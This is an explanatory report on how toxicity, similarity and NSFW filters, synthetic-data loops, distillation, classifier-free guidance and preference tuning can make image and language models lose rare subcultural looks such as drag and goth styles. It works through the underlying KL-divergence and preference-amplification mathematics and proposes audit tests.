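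Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in a sample of 500. In one, a writer called a drag queen one of a work's most compelling characters. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure overstates how often the filters are wrong in general.

Subcultural slang is harder for toxicity filters to judge, because it often sounds rude to outsiders. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. The toxicity classifier used to filter Dolma, an open text collection, marked 8% of them as toxic, and another classifier marked 31%. Reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but drag expressions such as "throw shade" and "drag family" could score just as high.

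Veloso and colleagues also measured how well small language models predicted the slang. All of the models did worse on nonbinary and drag slang than on the slang of other queer groups. Models trained on mixtures that included Common Crawl text generally did better than those whose mixtures included FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text. The filtering may explain this difference, but the mixtures differed in other ways too.

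Keeping more raw text may also make models more biased against queer people. The models that predicted queer slang better tended to score worse on a test of anti-queer bias, although the correlation could be due to chance (−0.34, p = 0.09). Veloso and colleagues suspect that much of the web text containing the slang is hostile or written by outsiders.

An auditor who checks only the filters that target offensive content may miss the biggest losses. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that the C4 word list removed 1–4.2% of mentions of named people and places. Filters that keep text resembling "high-quality" documents removed 11.2–44.6% of these mentions but left most of the toxic content in place.

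### Similarity and sexual-content filters for images

Image datasets also go through CLIP similarity filters. *Who's in and who's out?* replicated one that kept the best-matching 30% of 12.8 million image-caption pairs. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words, even though the filter was not designed to detect offensive content.

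The filter also increased the proportion of faces labelled male. In about 11,000 images in which software found exactly one face, there were 42% more faces labelled male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. The aesthetic predictor, by contrast, favoured captions that mention women, so an auditor can't assume that a group favoured by one filter will be kept by the next.

The cause of these differences is unclear. Some websites have better alt-text than others, and pages about LGBTQ+ people may happen to be on sites where it is poor. CLIP may also fail to connect an accurate but unfamiliar word with the picture. To test the second explanation, an auditor could give the same photograph two accurate captions, "a drag king on stage" and "a performer on stage", and compare their scores. If the more specific caption consistently scores lower, the filter is more likely to remove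 the examples the generator needs to learn the term.

Filters for sexual content, or NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers, classify the image alone. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three of them on more than 22,000 non-sexual photographs of people. All three wrongly flagged women more often than men. The largest gap was 17.9 percentage points, from a classifier that flagged 7.5% of one set of photographs overall. That works out to roughly 19% of the images of women and 1% of the images of men. Most of the women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing.

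Few men triggered the classifiers, but Leu and colleagues found that a significant portion of those who did had features associated with femininity or gender nonconformity. This is the closest evidence that a filter might remove a man in a dress because of how he looks. However, they inspected the photographs rather than counting these features, and the photographs had labels only for perceived men and women. A proper test would compare photographs of the same men in a dress and in a suit, with similar poses and equal amounts of bare skin.

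Combining classifiers makes false alarms more common. Aubin and colleagues removed 1.19 million images that at least one of three classifiers had flagged. They chose this rule to miss as little sexual content as possible, and accepted that it would discard some innocent pictures. If each classifier wrongly flagged 5% of drag photographs, and their errors were independent, the three together would remove about 14% (1 − 0.95³).

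Similar software can remove pictures before any crawl begins. The queer participants in the workshop described by Pranav and colleagues worried that creators often can't find out why a social media platform removed their work, or contest the decision. A crawler can't collect a photograph that a platform has already deleted, so comparing raw and filtered data would not detect this loss. An auditor would have to ask the performers what they posted and what disappeared.

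### When too few examples remain

An auditor can count the captions that remain after filtering, such as the nine with "transgender" in the strict LAION subset. The early Stable Diffusion models also trained on images with lower scores, so this count doesn't cover all their training data. It is also hard to interpret on its own, because a model learns less about a look from a hundred copies of one photograph than from a hundred photographs of different people. A look that combines familiar parts, such as a man and a dress, may also need fewer examples than one with a distinctive shape, such as a fursuit (a full-body animal costume).

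Calibrating the minimum caption count for each model is safer than applying a fixed one. The auditor can choose several dozen styles of dress whose caption counts in the training data vary widely, generate the same number of pictures of each, and ask people who know the styles which pictures are recognisable. Plotting the success rate against the logarithm of the caption count shows roughly where the model begins to fail. Common styles may also be simpler to draw, so it is fairest to compare styles of similar complexity.

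Image models produce a picture even for words that rarely or never appear in their training data. Simonen and colleagues gave the image service Midjourney 130 short prompts that it was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspellings and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Unrelated prompts repeatedly produced nearly the same pictures, which the researchers call default images. This term is narrower than "default output", which covers any detail the prompt leaves open. They identified ten default images, including a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The Tagalog word "pagpag", which refers to a dish made from scavenged leftovers, produced a painting of a woman with her face hidden by a cloud.

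Longer prompts usually hide gaps in a model's vocabulary. When Simonen and colleagues put an unknown word among known ones, Midjourney tended to draw the known words and leave out the unknown one. A user who asks for "a drag king waiting at a bus stop" might get an ordinary man at a bus stop, or a man with a crown. This looks like reversion, and the user can't tell from one picture whether the model learned the term but didn't apply it, or never learned it.

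An auditor could test the term alone by entering "drag king" and several made-up words as separate prompts, using the same starting noise for each because different noise can produce a different default image. If "drag king" gives the same picture as the made-up words, the model has probably learned little about what the term means. If the term alone produces a recognisable drag king but a prompt that adds the bus stop does not, the data contained enough examples and the failure has another cause.

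Users don't always notice the substitution. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 people a picture with a prompt that asked for a raven on a woman's head. The picture had been generated from a prompt with a nonsense word in place of "raven". The participants rated it 4.9 out of 7, slightly above the 4.6 they gave a picture generated from the prompt shown. When the nonsense word replaced "leaves and flowers", the mismatch was more obvious and the rating fell to 2.6. Someone unfamiliar with drag might likewise accept a picture of a generic man in a costume. The experiments used Midjourney 6.1 and earlier versions, and the researchers expect default images to become rarer as models learn more words.

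### Training on generated images

Datasets increasingly contain pictures made by other generators. About 13% of the images in MONET are synthetic. To make them, Aubin and colleagues took prompts from their captions and from an open collection, had a language model expand them and remove unsafe content, and gave them to three existing generators. They report that moderate amounts of synthetic images helped the trained model follow prompts better. But these images add no examples of a look that is missing from the prompts or that the generators can't draw.

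The risk is greater when the process repeats over several generations. Suppose a generator shows a rare look in one picture out of 1,000, and the next generator trains on 1,000 of its pictures. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the look (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If none does, the new generator has no examples to learn from, and neither will any later generator that trains only on its output. The chance of losing the look depends on the expected number of examples, not the size of the dataset. With three expected examples, it is about 5% in each generation.

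This calculation assumes that every generator reproduces its training data in the right proportions. A generator that overproduces common looks would lose the rare one faster. But if half of every training set consists of new photographs in which the look appears at its real frequency, the look's average frequency can't fall below half of that, and it can return after a generation in which it was absent.

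*At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (Porres and Gomez-Villa, 2024) summarises experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues, who trained image generators repeatedly on generated pictures. The models deteriorated when they trained only on synthetic images, and also when each generation reused one fixed set of real images alongside synthetic ones. They did not deteriorate when every generation received new real images. The summary gives no results for particular subcultures, so the effect on a rare style of dress is inferred from the arithmetic.

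A small group has few people who can supply new data, and some of them may stop sharing. Porres and Gomez-Villa sampled 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers on the art sites ArtStation and DeviantArt. Uploads by artists who were active before January 2022 fell until October 2023, while uploads by newer artists rose. The researchers attribute the fall to artists' fear that others would use or steal their work.

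The way the study divided the artists makes it hard to establish whether generators caused the decline among established artists and the growth among newer ones. Established artists could only continue or drop out, while the newer group started from zero by definition, so some decline in one and growth in the other would have appeared without generators. The study also didn't record what the artists drew. If the artists who leave include most of those who draw a particular subculture, later datasets could lose its look even though total uploads keep rising.

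## Why training and sampling can drop a rare look: the mathematics

An image generator may hardly ever draw a drag king even if photographs of drag kings pass every filter in fair numbers and with accurate captions. Mode-seeking objectives, which favor the peaks (modes) of a distribution, such as common looks, can explain such losses in some of the later stages. Researchers often blame these objectives, but that explanation is mostly wrong for main training.

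### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Imagine that the training photographs with a certain caption show only two looks, A in 95% of them and B in 5%. Let P stand for these shares and Q for the shares in the model's output. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. It has two directions:

forward KL = sum over looks of P × ln(P/Q)

reverse KL = sum over looks of Q × ln(Q/P)

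ln is the natural logarithm. Both quantities are 0 when the model matches the data exactly. Forward KL weights each look by its share of the data, so B counts even if the model never draws it. Reverse KL weights each look by its share of the model's own output, so a look the model never draws adds nothing to the sum.

| Share of B in the model's output | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (matches the data) | 0 | 0 |
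| 1% | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 0.1% | 0.148 | 0.046 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.051 |

A model that produces only A has an infinite forward KL, because the sum contains 0.05 × ln(0.05/0). Its reverse KL is ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves the general rule. If a model can produce only one of several non-overlapping looks and reproduces it perfectly, its reverse KL is −ln(that look's share of the data). Producing the most common look therefore gives the lowest reverse KL. A model that produced only B would have a reverse KL of 3.0.

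Reverse KL is still lowest when Q equals P, so a flexible model with perfect training would keep both looks. A model can lose B if it can't fit all of P, and B can stay lost if the model has stopped generating it and training doesn't push it to generate B again.

Forward KL doesn't give a very rare look much protection either. If a look makes up one picture in 1,000 and the model draws it a tenth as often as it should, forward KL is only about 0.0014 nats. A model with limited capacity could reduce forward KL more by slightly improving how it draws common looks.

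### What main training should preserve

A language model's main training minimises the average of −ln Q(next token) over real text. That average differs from forward KL only by the sum of P × ln P, which depends on the data alone, so minimising one minimises the other. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that the best solution for a simplified language model reproduces the frequencies in the training data. If B makes up 5% of the continuations in a given context, the ideal model gives B a probability of 5%.

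In their experiments, a small model trained on a block-stacking puzzle fell short of this ideal. It failed to learn some of the moves in the data, especially infrequent ones.

Diffusion models are trained on a squared error rather than a KL divergence, but this error is also averaged over real pictures. A network that ignores B will make large errors on every noisy picture of B in the training set. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier theory showing that sampling recovers the distribution of the data if the network's predictions are accurate. Main training alone should therefore keep B at roughly its share of the captioned pictures, although the rarest looks may be generated less often or less well.

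Generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, consist of two networks. One makes pictures, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network learns from the second's scores for its own pictures, so it gets no direct penalty for leaving out a look. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) notes that researchers first observed mode collapse, the loss of all but a few modes, in these networks.

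### Distillation into faster generators

Ordinary diffusion sampling is slow because it takes many steps. Distillation trains a "student" model to produce pictures similar to those of the original generator, the "teacher", in only a few steps. A widely used method, distribution matching distillation, minimises the reverse KL between the student's output distribution and the teacher's, which takes the place of P.

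*Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) explains why a lost look is hard to recover. Training calculates the loss only on pictures the student makes, so if the student has stopped drawing B, the training signal no longer pushes it back towards B.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, measured how much variety is lost in distillation. They made ten pictures for each of 100 prompts and used an image-recognition model to score how much the pictures for each prompt differed. Distilling Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 28 steps to four lowered this score by 20%, from 0.269 to 0.214. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it fell by 17%, from 0.283 to 0.236. The teacher models already used guidance, so this loss came on top of any that guidance had caused.

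The problem didn't show up in common quality scores. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the four-step student scored higher than its teacher on the LAION aesthetic predictor (5.61 against 5.33) and on HPS, a measure of general appeal. A developer relying on those two scores would have concluded that distillation had improved the model.

Most of the loss of variety occurred in the student's first step, when the picture is still nearly pure noise. Tang and colleagues replaced that step with the teacher's steps over the same interval and left the student's other three unchanged. Variety rose from 0.214 to 0.312, above the teacher's own score. They then trained a tiny add-on, active only in the first step, that raised the student's score to 0.294. The later steps can evidently produce varied pictures if the first step gives them varied starting points.

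A variety score covers the whole picture, including the background and the pose, so it can't show whether rare looks disappeared before common ones, as expected under reverse KL, or whether the recovered variety includes rare looks. The prediction also doesn't follow from few-step sampling alone. *sDMD* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a second term to the objective that encourages the student to cover all the teacher's modes. Its students needed only two to four steps and produced more varied output than a standard reverse-KL method.

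### Guidance favours the most recognisable version

At each sampling step, a generator with guidance makes one prediction with the caption and one without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without caption + w × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

The number w is the guidance strength. At w = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the caption, and higher values push the picture further in the direction the caption suggests. (Some papers count from 0, so their w is one lower.) The usual justification is that the resulting pictures follow this idealised target:

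target share of picture x ∝ p(x) × p(c|x)^w

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Here p(x) is how common the picture x is regardless of its caption, and p(c|x) is the probability that a picture like x has the caption c.

Suppose only two looks are relevant to the caption "a goth". Look A is a corset and black lipstick, and look B is a plain black coat with silver rings. Ignoring captions, A and B occur in the ratio 70:30. The caption appears on 60% of pictures of A and 20% of pictures of B, so it is three times as likely for A. With guidance weight w, the odds of A against B are then (70/30) × 3^w.

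| Guidance strength w | Odds of A against B | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 21 to 1 | 4.5% |
| 4.5 | 327 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 7.5 | about 8,800 to 1 | 0.01% |

Raising w from 1 to 7.5 multiplies the odds by 3^6.5, or about 1,260. Strengths of this size are realistic, since Tang and colleagues ran their two teachers at 7 and 4.5.

The same arithmetic also turns a look into a caricature. Suppose that each additional marker, such as a choker or a top hat, doubles the probability that a picture has the caption "a goth". An extra marker then doubles a picture's weight in the target at w = 1 but multiplies it by 181 at w = 7.5, so most pictures in the target show people wearing every marker at once.

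Guidance favours looks that make the caption most likely, and these aren't always the most common looks. For the prompt "a man in a dress", a man in a suit fits the caption badly, so stronger guidance should make reversion less frequent. It should also favour the kind of man in a dress whom people most readily describe in those words, perhaps a performer in an evening gown. With "a person at a bus stop", guidance may increase omission, because people who caption a photograph of a goth are likely to write "goth" rather than just "person". If two looks make the caption equally likely, guidance of any strength leaves their ratio unchanged in the target distribution.

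### Real guided sampling is less extreme than the formula

The target formula describes clean pictures, but a generator works on noisy ones. Raising p(c|x) to a power and then adding noise gives a different distribution from adding noise first. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that guided sampling therefore misses the target. In their simplest example, two classes of data don't overlap and every member of a class fits its label equally well, so the target is the same for all values of w above 0. Yet as w increased, the samples moved to the edge of their class farthest from the other class.

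They call these extreme points "archetypes". In the goth example, guidance could favour the goths who look least like everyone else, even if every goth picture were equally likely to have the caption. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) limits this result by showing that, with many classes and dimensions, only classes on the outside of the data drift to their edges. Dress that differs sharply from everyday clothing may well be on the outside, but the theorem can't establish that for real photographs.

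Chidambaram and colleagues also show that if guidance is strong enough, even a small error in the model's predictions can send samples outside the data. This may be why heavily guided pictures look distorted. If a model has learned a rare look poorly, that look might have a narrower range of safe guidance strengths.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) finds a limit to the loss of variety. It observes that generators draw much worse pictures without a caption than with one, so it represents the captioned pictures as several separate clusters and the uncaptioned ones as a single blurred average. This makes it possible to calculate the guided distribution exactly. In this model, guidance pushes each cluster further from the average, which exaggerates its distinctive features. Guidance also gives more weight to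 pictures near one central image, the one the sampler would produce from starting noise of zero. But this extra weight is bounded, so other clusters can survive.

They tested the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, an image generator, using prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two versions at w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. For each prompt, they used the same 512 starting noises at every value of w. As w rose, a larger share of the pictures matched the central image's version, but some variety remained even at high values.

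The tests used simple features rather than subcultural dress, but they are good evidence that the idealised odds of 8,800 to 1 are too pessimistic. They also suggest a quick way to find the look that stronger guidance should favour. An auditor could prompt the generator for "a goth", starting from ordinary noise with its coarse structure removed, and see which look it produces. Pfrommer and colleagues used this kind of noise because starting noise of exactly zero often gave faulty pictures.

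### Preference tuning turns a majority into near-unanimity

Preference tuning commonly maximises this quantity:

average reward − β × reverse KL between the tuned model and the reference model

The reference model is the model before this stage, and the reward is the reward model's score. β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the tuned model close to the reference model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works out the penalty's effect when raters disagree about two possible outputs, A and B.

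Let p be the proportion of comparisons in which raters choose A. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these votes exactly will give the two outputs rewards r(A) and r(B) such that

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Now let a be the reference model's share of A, and q the tuned model's share. The quantity to maximise is

q × r(A) + (1 − q) × r(B) − β × [q × ln(q/a) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − a))]

At the maximum, a small change in q makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives

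ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(a/(1 − a)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

Replacing the difference in rewards with ln(p/(1 − p)) and removing the logarithms gives the theorem:

q/(1 − q) = a/(1 − a) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The output odds equal the reference odds times the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that language-model developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. In the table, the reference model produces A and B equally often.

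| β | Power 1/β | Share of B if 20% of votes favour it | Share of B if 45% of votes favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0001% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 100 | effectively 0 | 0.0000002% |

When raters prefer A to B by 80:20 and β = 0.1, the tuned model produces A 99.9999% of the time. When they split 55:45 at the same β, it produces B about 12% of the time. The model matches the raters' proportions only when β = 1.

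A look can dominate the output without being the favourite of a majority. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to any number of outputs, replacing p with the share of people who like each output best. Suppose a generator draws four styles of drag equally often, and 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of raters like them best, respectively. At β = 0.1, the tuned model would draw the first style 94.6% of the time, the second 5.3%, the third 0.09%, and the fourth about once in a million pictures.

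Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected outputs without a reward model, has the same optimum. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, explain the step that makes this possible. At the optimum, an output's reward equals β × ln(tuned probability/reference probability) plus a constant, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. In a comparison of A with B the constant cancels, leaving

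p/(1 − p) = [(q/a)/((1 − q)/(1 − a))]^β

Raising both sides to the power 1/β gives the theorem again, so a developer can't avoid the amplification just by switching from a reward model to DPO.

### Why KL regularisation both protects and fails a minority

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use the same mathematics to prove what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They argue that the optimum multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, which is always greater than zero, so any output the reference model can produce keeps some probability.

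Both results are correct, and the size of β reconciles them. In the 80:20 example, B's probability is above zero but too small to be much use to someone who wants a picture of a drag king. An auditor would need about 3.1 million pictures for a 95% chance of seeing B once. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum concentrates on the highest rewards as the coefficient approaches zero, and their training used a coefficient of 0.01.

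Without the KL penalty, the best strategy would be to produce only the output with the highest reward. The penalty keeps B possible, but developers give it too little weight to keep B common. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the penalty itself, which is somewhat misleading. A larger weight, β, would preserve more variety, but it would also keep the model closer to its earlier behavior, including its flaws. Slocum and colleagues' proposed alternative controls these two effects separately.

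The theorem also describes the optimum, and actual training can do worse. *SAGE* (2026) points out that KL-regularised training tends to neglect outputs that would earn a reward but the reference model rarely produces. If a generator draws a look in one picture out of 1,000 and training uses groups of eight pictures per prompt, the look will appear in about 0.8% of the groups. In the others, the reward model has no picture of the look to score.

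Sinha and colleagues describe another way a common look can increase its lead over a rarer one. Under plain reward maximisation, the push on an output is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose raters like A and B equally and give both a reward of 1, while botched pictures get 0. If the generator produces 60% A, 30% B and 10% botched pictures, the average reward is 0.9 and both looks have an advantage of 0.1. A's push is 0.06 and B's is 0.03, so A becomes more common relative to B even though raters like them equally.

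The effect weakens as the botched pictures disappear. If every output had the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and Sinha and colleagues' equation would give no drift, although they write that collapse doesn't depend on unequal rewards. Random variation in sampling could still favour one look.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how far a trained model can end up from its target distribution. It used very simple language models, in which each token depends only on the one before, and β = 0.02. Across eight starting models, an average of 99.6% of the tuned outputs were valid, but the total variation distance from the target averaged 0.70, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Other models of the same kind could get to 0.36, so limited capacity was only part of the reason.

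Mode-seeking (reverse-KL) training may damage unrelated abilities less than forward-KL training does, even as it narrows the answers to the prompts it trains on. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training on a model's own outputs, as reverse-KL methods do, can shift one mode while leaving others undisturbed. Forward-KL training on new examples can pull probability away from what the model already knew.

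### What the theorem assumes

The derivation treats all raters as one population with one reward. An 80:20 split could mean that four-fifths of people always prefer A, or that everyone chooses A four times out of five, and the formula gives the same result in both cases. In a dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that was probably random error. Amplifying the majority helps when the minority votes are mistakes, but does harm when they are the real preferences of a small group, such as goths.

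It also assumes that the reward model reproduces the vote shares exactly and that the possible outputs fall into a few separate types. In practice, pictures vary continuously, and a reward model may give a picture of a man in a dress a lower score because of a badly drawn hand rather than his clothes.

The values of β come from language models, so the percentages in the table don't carry over to image generators. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. The penalty also takes a different form in diffusion models. A language model can calculate the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but a diffusion model has no such simple product for a finished picture. Methods for tuning it rely instead on quantities from the denoising steps, so the same β can mean a much stronger or weaker penalty.

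An auditor can instead estimate the power from the pictures:

effective power = ln(odds after tuning/odds before tuning)/ln(p/(1 − p))

Suppose look B falls from 30% of pictures to 5% after tuning, and raters prefer A by 60:40. The odds of A have risen from 2.33 to 19, a factor of about 8.1. This is the raters' odds of 1.5 raised to an effective power of about 5.2, equivalent to a β of 0.19 in the formula. If different pairs of looks give very different powers, the simple theorem doesn't describe that generator well.

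### Predictions for each stage

The stages make different predictions, and an auditor with access to the intermediate models can compare them.

| Stage | Prediction for a rare look | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | Appears at about its share of the pictures with that caption, with the largest shortfalls for the rarest looks | Training pictures and base-model output at w = 1 |
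| Distillation | Appears less often in the few-step student than in its teacher | Teacher and student on the same prompts |
| Guidance | Becomes rarer as w rises if it signals the caption weakly, and commoner if it signals it strongly; the surviving versions have more markers | One model at several values of w |
| Preference tuning | Rises or falls according to raters' votes, with lopsided votes having far more effect than close ones | The same model before and after tuning, at w = 1 |

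The most informative test case is a look that is rare in the data but slightly more popular with raters than its common alternative, because distillation should make it rarer and preference tuning should make it more common. If the reference model produces the look 5% of the time and 55% of raters prefer it, the theorem predicts that tuning with β = 0.1 will raise its share to 28%.

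## What preference tuning does to minority looks in practice

According to the formula for majority amplification, preference tuning can nearly eliminate a look that a clear majority of raters vote against. Whether that happens to goths or men in dresses depends on how people vote and what reward models learn from the votes. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) checked the documentation of the 18 open models on the image leaderboard of LMArena, a site where visitors choose between two generators' pictures. Ten had gone through preference tuning, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear.

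*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, an audit, found that two generators produced pictures of mostly young, light-skinned people. One of them, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, was among the three without preference tuning. A generator can probably acquire a narrow range of faces before any tuning, so showing what tuning adds requires comparing the same model before and after.

### Raters favour attractive faces

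Mannering and colleagues analysed answers from 47 people, each of whom ranked 20 sets of four faces and then rated every face for attractiveness from 0 to 100. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. They asked some participants to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference".

Between two real photographs, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). Attractiveness should have made little difference if participants had judged only technical quality. However, they rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

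The researchers used these votes to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. In 10,000 runs, they matched less attractive real photographs (average attractiveness rating 34) against more attractive generated faces (68). The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning two-thirds of comparisons. When the real photographs were the more attractive set, they led by only about 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also smaller (10 instead of 34). The researchers chose these pairings to show that a leaderboard could be distorted, so the result doesn't measure the error in any existing one.

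If a generator starts with two looks equally common, the formula implies that tuning on a two-to-one vote will make the preferred look about 1,000 times as common as the other at β = 0.1. But participants in the study judged faces, not clothes, and each used their own standard of attractiveness, so a goth with a conventionally handsome face might gain from this bias.

### What reward models learn from the votes

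To find out which features affect a reward model's score, Mannering and colleagues used software to strengthen or weaken 40 features, such as "young" or "wearing lipstick", one at a time in 100 portraits. They made four versions of each edit, for a total of 16,000 pictures. Five models trained on human preferences then scored the pictures against the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows how strongly some of the edits correlated with the models' scores.

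| Preference model | Correlation with "attractive" | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young 0.56, wearing lipstick 0.51 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes −0.39, wearing necklace −0.34 |

Attractiveness was the strongest correlate for every model except ImageReward. ImageReward's raters were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well the image matched the prompt, which may be why beauty had less influence on it. Several of these models were built from CLIP, which showed no such pattern, so the preference for beauty probably came from the votes.

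The editing software may have changed more than the named feature. Strengthening "wearing lipstick" may also make a face look more feminine, so the positive correlation can't show that PickScore would favour a man in black lipstick. Real photographs avoid this problem, and in two collections of them, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's judgements of attractiveness.

A bias towards beauty matters most when the user asks for something else. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position* with 300 captions of everyday photographs. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. Generators made a picture from each version, original and rewritten, and each reward model had to choose the picture that better fitted the rewritten caption. The same language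 model supplied the correct answers, and its judgements agreed well with human raters' (kappa = 0.80).

BLIP and CLIP, which have no preference training, chose correctly 96.5% and 91.3% of the time. PickScore was right 85.1% of the time, HPSv2.1 56.5% and HPSv3 38.1%, which is worse than chance. Some of the preference models build on CLIP or BLIP, so the rewritten captions were evidently not too complicated for this kind of model. When a prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 chose the angry face 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. Tuning a generator with HPSv3 might therefore make it harder to get a picture of a scowling punk.

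How HPSv3's developers collected votes may have contributed. Guo and colleagues point out that raters had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time to take part, and that training used only pairs of pictures on which raters agreed almost completely. These rules would tend to exclude pictures that divide people, as drag may do deliberately.

### Searching for the starting noise with the highest score

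Scores alone can't show how a picture will change when someone optimises for them. One way to find out is to leave the generator as it is and search for starting noise that leads to a higher-scoring picture. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, did this with three generators that produce a picture in a single step. The method makes a picture, scores it, and calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score fastest. It then makes that change and starts again, for 100 rounds:

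new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of (regularisation + λ × reward)

The regularisation term keeps the noise from becoming too unusual. A positive λ raises the reward, and a negative one lowers it. The generator's weights never change, so this method isn't preference tuning. It shows the direction in which a reward pushes pictures, but not how far a tuned generator's pictures would shift.

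In one test, the researchers found noise that made a neutral prompt, such as "photo of a doctor", produce a person of a particular race and gender. They then optimised that noise with HPS, ImageReward or CLIP, using the same prompt. After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, software classified more than 80% of the pictures that had originally shown Black people as showing White people. Across all non-White groups, the share reclassified as White was 89.2% with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. ImageReward also changed the software's classification from female to male in more than 39% of the pictures first classified as female.

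Pictures of non-White people were much more likely to keep their classification when the researchers lowered the reward than when they raised it. This makes it less likely that just any disturbance to the noise returns the picture to the generator's usual White doctor.

A separate test used prompts that named the person's gender and often an ordinary activity, such as eating a pizza. Optimising for PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Earlier audits found that classifiers of this kind may be more sensitive to women's bodies, which could exaggerate the difference. But the researchers also measured the proportion of visible skin, and it rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

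The software that assigned race and gender compared each picture with portraits of people who had described themselves as female or male and as belonging to one of four racial groups. It had to classify androgynous people as female or male. If a conventionally feminine woman became an androgynous one, the software might record a change from female to male, so the 39% figure doesn't measure what happened to gender nonconformity.

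The neutral prompts did not specify race, so those results concern default output. Mannering and colleagues used the same optimisation method to test a direct request, "a photo of an unattractive face". They made 5,000 pictures with each of three generators and raised the pictures' HPSv2.1 scores in 20 steps. A model trained on human ratings then estimated the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 had access to the prompt, but its scores still rose as the faces matched the request less closely. This is reversion, although it came from optimising the noise and not from tuning the generator.

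HPSv2.1 also made faces more feminine. In a smaller test of 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed from female to male. ImageReward had pushed many faces in the opposite direction, so reward models do not all favour the same gender. A reward that feminises faces could turn "a man in a dress" into a woman in a dress, while one that masculinises them might keep the man and change his clothes. Neither study tested such a prompt.

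### Image generators before and after tuning

Mannering and colleagues also changed the weights of two generators, tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, to score higher on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator to score higher on PickScore. Estimated attractiveness rose in both, and the faces became noticeably younger and more often female. After tuning, the small generator also often produced White faces from the same noise that had previously produced non-White ones.

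Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a related loss of variety in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. Their example images from tuned generators repeat much the same face, style, layout and lighting, even though the prompts asked for different ones. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the images can't establish how common it is, but they do suggest that naming a trait in the prompt may not be enough to get it.

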